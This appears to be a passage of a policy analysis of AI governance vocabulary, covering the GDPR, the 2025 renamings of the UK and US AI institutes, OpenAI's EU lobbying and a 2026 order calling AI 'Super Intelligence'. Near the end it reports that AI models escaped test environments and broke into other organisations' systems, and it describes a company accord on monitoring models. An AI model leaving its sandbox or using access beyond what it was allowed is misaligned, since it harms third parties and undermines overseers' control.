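Many officials also had legal powers to act on bias. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination in employment. The Supreme Court held in 1971 that an employer can break that law unintentionally by using a test that disproportionately excludes Black applicants and isn't properly related to the job. A similar question arises when software screens applicants. US lenders must also give reasons when they refuse credit, which is close to a demand for explainable AI.

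European law is an even clearer common cause. The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016, and it took effect in May 2018. Article 5 includes "fairness", "transparency" and "accountability" among its principles for handling personal data. Fairness here mostly means dealing honestly with people about their data, which is not the same as avoiding bias. Still, a binding law contained the three most common values on vendors' lists before Nadella published his essay in June 2016. Article 22 also gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions made entirely by machine. The EU had a similar rule as early as 1995.

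Companies had to prepare for the GDPR in the same months that they wrote their AI principles. Microsoft and Google could plausibly have drawn on words their lawyers were already using. The AI ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed also appealed to the law when they wanted a product changed. Words that governments seem to have taken from companies may therefore have originated in a statute.

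Regulators had no equivalent law on loss of control. A data protection authority that wanted to investigate a hiring tool had powers, staff and earlier cases to draw on. The same authority would have struggled to justify spending money on self-improving AI. This difference largely explains why agencies with limited remits wrote narrow texts, but it explains less about the OECD's principles.

### The limits of the systems then in use

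In 2016 the Council described a "broad chasm" between general AI and the systems of the day, which could label pictures, translate text or recommend products. People had to build or adapt each system for its task. These products could discriminate, invade privacy or crash a car, but they could not escape their owners' control. A regulator who looked only at software on the market would have chosen roughly the same subjects as those on Microsoft's list.

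That changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) note in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems surprised EU legislators in 2023. Within a year of the release, governments were discussing loss of control at an international summit. They kept the older vocabulary, which suggests that it had not been much of a barrier.

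The timing is less decisive than it looks, because AI developers began promoting terms such as "frontier AI" in 2023, the same year the new abilities arrived. Someone who believes that companies' words direct officials' attention can therefore also cite that year as confirmation.

The limited abilities of AI products also cannot explain why some people wrote about loss of control much earlier. The researchers who drew up the Asilomar principles in 2017 and the EU experts who drafted a passage on self-improving AI in 2018 were looking at the same products as everyone else. Those products made a narrow focus natural, but other drafters could also have looked further ahead.

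### Does concern about one risk reduce concern about another?

The narrowing claim rests on the assumption that attention is limited, so that more attention to fairness leaves less for catastrophe. Critics who think warnings about extinction distract people from present harm also assume that attention is limited.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the critics' version in three online experiments. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. They assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions on a single topic, which was existential risks, immediate harms or AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes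 were, or how serious they would be.

In a series of experiments, headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not fall consistently, and on some measures it rose slightly. In every group of the third experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

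One result in the second experiment did suggest a distraction effect. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of comparisons, the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051), and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Overall, the experiments are good evidence against a strong distraction effect on the public.

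Hoes and Gilardi reported how existential-risk headlines affected concern about present harms. The narrowing claim runs in the opposite direction, so their findings are less informative about it. Testing it would require checking whether reading about bias makes people less worried about catastrophe. Their public dataset could help, since one group read only about immediate harms.

The results may not carry over to regulators either. A survey participant can worry about two things at once, but an agency has to divide its staff and money. Suppose an office of ten people spends a year on a standard for bias in hiring software. Even if all ten were very worried about loss of control, the office would still publish nothing about it. An agency also works with the same headings for years, while the participants read five headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026),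 a review of research on how people perceive AI, accepts the finding about individuals but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

Some policymakers treat attention as limited. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee in the UK concluded that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. But the White House had argued in 2016 that work on present risks would build the capacity to handle larger ones. If that is right, attention to fairness could eventually help with loss of control. NIST later added weapons risks to a framework it had built around trustworthy AI, which gives this idea a little support.

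*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides the distraction argument into steps that also apply to the claim that borrowed vocabulary narrowed regulators' focus. One has to show that an effect exists, that the talk blamed for it was the cause, and that the effect drew attention away from something else. For the vocabulary of responsible AI, there is evidence of a gap in the official texts, but little for the other two steps.

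### OpenAI's lobbying over scope

A company can keep its products outside a law without changing how anyone talks about risk, as OpenAI's approach to the EU's AI Act in 2022 shows. In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) reported in TIME on documents obtained under freedom of information rules. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022, and the company sent EU officials a seven-page paper that September.

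EU governments were then considering whether general-purpose systems should fall under the Act's high-risk duties. OpenAI argued that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", although customers might put it to high-risk uses. Its main requests concerned scope:

- **General-purpose systems:** A draft exempted providers that ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions, unless they had good reason to expect misuse. OpenAI wanted to keep the exemption for providers that assessed the possibility of misuse periodically and took reasonable steps against it.
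- **Generated text and pictures:** A proposal in the European Parliament would have made a system high-risk if it produced text that people could mistake for a human's. OpenAI preferred to rely on the Act's rules about labelling AI content.
- **Safety updates:** OpenAI wanted to be able to change a system to make it safer without going through a new official assessment first.
- **Work and education:** It argued that drafting a job advertisement or an exam question should not count as high-risk.

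Some of this was reasonable. OpenAI pointed out that the draft exemption might reward providers for not looking into misuse, since a firm that never investigated would have no reason to expect any. But together, the changes would have spared OpenAI's main products from the strictest duties. Daniel Leufer of Access Now summarised the message as "trust us to self-regulate".

The text that Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default, and it left out the proposal on generated text. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights said of OpenAI, "They got what they asked for." But Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar limits, so OpenAI's contribution is uncertain. Parliament also created separate duties for "foundation models", including risk assessments, which OpenAI told TIME it had supported.

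None of these requests depended on the vocabulary of responsible AI. OpenAI opened its paper with its mission to make artificial general intelligence safe and beneficial, and cited its 2018 charter, but it could have asked for the same exemptions if it had written "trustworthy" or "ethical" instead. OpenAI's founding language focused on catastrophic risk more than other companies' did, and OpenAI still tried to limit the duties on general models.

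OpenAI's lobbying cannot explain why the Commission's 2021 proposal had no duties for such models, because the company first met Commission officials about the Act more than a year later. But the lobbying does show that a regulatory text can be narrow for reasons a study of its vocabulary would miss. A researcher who found few mentions of dangerous capabilities in a law might blame borrowed words when the real cause was an argument over which products the law should cover.

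### Recent studies of industry influence

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine questions related to the narrowing claim but don't test it directly. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examines news articles about large international AI events for signs of corporate influence. It identifies 27 patterns, some of which resemble the methods of tobacco, drug and oil companies, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News coverage can provide evidence that companies try to control how people talk about AI, but not of what regulators would have written if the companies had said nothing.

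*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) looks at how industry framed AI in six US Senate hearings. The hearings took place in 2023 and 2024, after legislators had started to pay attention to frontier AI, so they provide little evidence about the period in which the gap developed.

An experiment like Hoes and Gilardi's could test the claim more directly if the participants were officials. Researchers could ask one group to plan an AI law under the headings on Microsoft's list, a second under those of the Asilomar principles, and a third with no headings. If the group using Microsoft's headings mentioned loss of control less often than the group with none, that would be the first direct evidence that the headings themselves narrow what officials consider.

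## What changes when a government changes the words?

No one appears to have tested experimentally whether vocabulary directs officials' attention, but governments have provided a rough test several times since 2025 by renaming institutes, subjects and finally the technology itself. If vocabulary does direct attention, officials should look at different risks after a change of name, even when their legal powers stay the same. The test is rough because politicians usually rename something after they have changed their minds about it, so the new priorities may have led to the new name rather than resulted from it.

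### Britain's institute gives up "safety" and bias

The UK's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The government had founded it around the time of the November 2023 Bletchley Park summit to test advanced models. The institute had no power to make companies hand over their models, and it gained none when it was renamed.

Kyle's department announced that the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office.

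Bias had been a small part of the institute's work. In an early test, its researchers asked a language model to suggest careers for a teenager who liked history and French. The model suggested diplomat far more often when the researchers described the parents as wealthy. After February 2025, tests like this fell outside the institute's stated focus.

The institute kept working on loss of control. Its research agenda of May 2025 covered autonomous systems and ways of controlling them, and in July it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. Its researchers also kept studying how chatbots change people's political views, so the institute did not drop every social question when it adopted the word "security". Since the change, it has put its budget at about £66 million a year, which does not suggest a retreat.

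This narrowed the remit in the opposite direction from the one critics of company vocabulary describe, since fairness was removed and catastrophic risk remained. The new word probably contributed little to this. Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, and officials excluded bias in a separate sentence that they could have written under the old name. They may have had Washington in mind, since three days earlier US Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

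### The American institute becomes a center for standards

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, also dropped the word "safety" on 3 June 2025, when he renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security to justify "censorship and regulations". Yet he kept the institute's work on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. He added the tasks of assessing rival countries' AI systems and opposing foreign rules he considered burdensome for American companies.

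As part of the first of these tasks, CAISI published an evaluation that autumn of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, covering their security flaws and their tendency to repeat Chinese government positions. American developers cooperated voluntarily both before and after the change, under agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in August 2024. The institute had always been small, with up to $10 million from Congress in 2024. Its founding director, Elizabeth Kelly, left four months before it was renamed.

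A less visible edit in March 2025 bears more directly on responsible AI. Will Knight reported in Wired that the institute had sent a new agreement to its research partners, which included companies and universities. The earlier version had asked for work on "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness". The new one dropped all three terms and asked partners to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". A federal agency was removing a label that consultancies had begun to promote eight years earlier, along with the fairness work that critics had complained the label favoured.

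### What the White House wanted out of NIST's framework

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk management framework. The plan set no deadline.

The three subjects take up little of the 2023 text. One item under "govern" is for organisations to prioritise diversity, equity and inclusion in the workforce that manages AI risks. Another item is for them to assess the environmental effects of training and running models. False information is covered mainly in the separate 2024 profile for generative AI. The White House did not list fairness for removal, so a company that followed a revised framework would still have to consider whether its hiring software rejected older applicants too often. In the same plan, the White House called for research on interpreting and controlling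 AI systems.

The framework is voluntary, so deleting a passage from it does not directly change anyone's legal duties. But it could affect the legal defence in Texas that is tied to NIST's latest guidance. If NIST removed the material on misinformation from the generative AI profile, a company in Texas that had never considered whether its chatbot spread false information could have a stronger claim to the defence.

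### A new meaning for "unbiased"

President Trump signed an order on language models the day the plan came out. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes it as keeping federal agencies from using models with "ideological biases or social agendas". The order's two "Unbiased AI Principles" are that a model must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and that its developer must not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers.

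Almost every earlier text on responsible AI used "bias" to mean something else. A language model that an agency buys to summarise applications for disability benefits could pass a test for either kind of bias and fail a test for the other. Under the older meaning, the agency would test whether the summaries leave out important facts more often for some groups of applicants than for others. Under the 2025 meaning, it would look for instructions from the developer that make the model favour a political view.

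That December, the White House budget office turned the principles into purchasing rules. Agencies must write the principles into contracts for language models, and a vendor that breaks them and does not fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay to remove the system. Vendors can show compliance partly with documents such as model cards. The rules bind only companies that sell to the federal government, but those include most of the large American developers, which may not want to maintain a separate model for the government.

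Here the government kept the word "bias" but completely changed the duty attached to it, so counting the word's appearances in federal documents would miss the change.

### Where "superintelligence" came from

The idea of superintelligence came from academics. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected it to build better machines, which would build better ones still. In a 1998 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual definition of "superintelligence", an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". His 2014 book *Superintelligence* argued that people might be unable to control such a system, and made the word common among people worried about losing control of AI.

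Companies later adopted the word "superintelligence", both to warn of a danger and to promise a benefit. In July 2023 OpenAI warned that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and pledged a fifth of its computing power to the problem of controlling it, but it disbanded the team responsible less than a year later. In 2025 Meta named its main AI group Superintelligence Labs, and Mark Zuckerberg offered everyone a "personal superintelligence".

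The warning has since returned at Meta. Its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, recently wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of systems a thousand times more capable than they are (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Newsweek). The head of a smaller AI company told Giella that superintelligence "surpasses the best human minds across virtually every field". That is close to Bostrom's wording, so the academic definition has survived years of use by companies.

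### The order of 29 September 2026

Trump gave "super intelligence" a third meaning when he ordered US agencies to use it as their term for AI. In September 2026 he argued at the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the first won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and that the order mentions no other consultation. Developers had made the term familiar, but no company is known to have asked for the change.

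The president signed the order, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), on 29 September. Agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, press releases, websites, reports and policy documents. They also "will not acknowledge" the old terms wherever the order applies, according to the text quoted in *The government stops saying AI* (Inside the Suits, 2026), a page that tracks how the order is carried out. The order sets no deadline for the switch.

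The order uses "Super Intelligence" for whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, so the legal definition did not change. That definition, in *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people. Congress took the wording almost unchanged from the OECD's 2019 definition. The new term therefore covers an agency's spam filter, its software for spotting fraudulent claims and the most capable model on the market, and the law treats each of them as it did before.

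Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants also keep their wording, the law firm Wiley explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Wiley still saw a risk for companies if federal terms came to differ from those in state laws, international standards and their own compliance programmes. Dickey's *AI by any other name*, an analysis for privacy professionals, also treated the order as a problem of terminology rather than law, at least for now.

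The order could later change more than terminology. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence, including any changes to the existing definition of AI. No proposal appears to have become public by 6 December, when Giella still gave the old statutory definition as the current one. Kratsios had to send his proposal to the President, so he may have met the deadline without anyone outside the government seeing the text.

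### How agencies used the new term

Agencies adopted the term "Super Intelligence" unevenly. On 2 October, AI.gov, the government's site on its AI policy, used "AI" 45 times and never used "Super Intelligence". Inside the Suits recorded that by 29 October the site had a new title, "SI.gov", and no longer used "AI". A researcher who measured the government's interest in AI by counting the word would conclude that interest had fallen to zero in four weeks. Pham and colleagues found state and federal bills using terms such as "artificial intelligence", a method that would miss any future bill that used only the new term.

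Other agencies were slower or got the term wrong. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026) reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement asked companies for "SI-powered" surveillance of detention centres, while recent press releases from the health department did not use the new language. The Federal Trade Commission wrote "superintelligence" as one word, the industry's spelling for something else. The National Institutes of Health put up a banner warning visitors that they might see both terms.

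In December, Giella found that officials were mostly complying, but both terms still appeared on some agencies' pages. The State Department described a supply-chain agreement as its main effort on "Super Intelligence" and then wrote "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, but half of the 12 projects it listed for one of its offices had "AI" in their names.

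The government also applied the new term to earlier policies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), the fact sheet for the order, mentions the previous administration's "SI policies", although that administration never used the term. Anyone tracing vocabulary through official documents will now have to check each term against an original copy, because the wording on a page may have been changed after the date it shows.

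The more serious difficulty is that people still use "superintelligence" in its old sense. Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress in early December to ban superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than people. Under the order's definition, his proposal would also ban spam filters. Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for models at or near "the high bar of super intelligence". California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

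A federal official who wants to write about a system that might escape human control can therefore no longer use the most familiar word for it. That could make the subject harder to raise, which would fit the narrowing claim. But officials can still write "loss of control". Nobody has shown that any agency stopped work on the problem because of the order, though two months is too short a time to tell.

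### What companies promised the same day

On 29 September, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "Super Intelligence" in the accord's title refers to AI in general. If words steered attention strongly, this usage might be expected to turn officials toward extreme risks.

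The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
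2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and sees that the company acts on them.

The accord's structure looks like ordinary corporate risk management, in which managers run the controls, a second team checks them, and auditors report to the board. Companies and consultants have used versions of it for many years, so auditors and compliance staff would recognise it. The resemblance does not show who drafted the accord.

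Recent events explain the contents better than the new name does. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. The promise about models that hack other systems responds directly to these cases, and the companies could have made the same promise, word for word, in an "Accord on Artificial Intelligence".

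Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, read the accord as a decision to let the industry regulate itself. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". The signatories accepted that governments might one day write the measures into law.

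On paper, the accord goes further than California's SB 53 on independent audits, which legislators dropped from the bill. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety, Mascellino reports. But the accord is voluntary, whereas California can sue a large developer that breaks its own safety framework.

### Which renamings changed duties

| Change | Legal definition | Duties | Staff or money |
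|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute, February 2025 | None before or after | Companies still cooperate voluntarily; bias and free speech left the institute's focus | New team on criminal misuse |
| US institute, June 2025 | None before or after | Companies still cooperate voluntarily; staff also assess foreign models | Founding director had already left |
| NIST framework, July 2025 | Not affected by the instruction | None directly; a revision could alter the Texas defence | NIST has to do the rewriting |
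| "Unbiased AI" rules, July and December 2025 | New meaning of "unbiased" in federal contracts | Vendors must meet the two principles or risk losing the contract | Vendors can have to pay for removing a system |
| "Super Intelligence", September 2026 | Unchanged while the proposal is pending | None for companies; agencies must change their wording | Staff time spent on editing |

Only the purchasing rules gave companies new duties, and their central term was an old one. The two institutes changed what their staff worked on because ministers announced new priorities along with the new names. The September order has so far changed only a label. Colorado's 2026 law is similar to the purchasing rules, since removing the term "algorithmic discrimination" also removed a duty to prevent it. In both cases, changing a word had legal force because the word was part of a rule that someone had to obey.

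Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, kept the term "artificial intelligence" throughout, and it gave officials more new work on dangerous capabilities than the order that replaced that term. Order 14409 directed agencies to protect federal systems against AI-enabled attacks and to work with companies on security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It also encouraged developers to give the government 30 days of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

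Kratsios's proposal could still make "Super Intelligence" more than a new label. Wiley expects it to affect the laws behind NIST's work on AI standards and behind AI research at the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department. If Congress replaced the present definition with one that covered only systems near or above human ability, a program that ranks job applicants would no longer count, and NIST might lose its clearest legal basis for writing guidance on it. If Congress kept the broad definition under the new name, NIST could continue as before.
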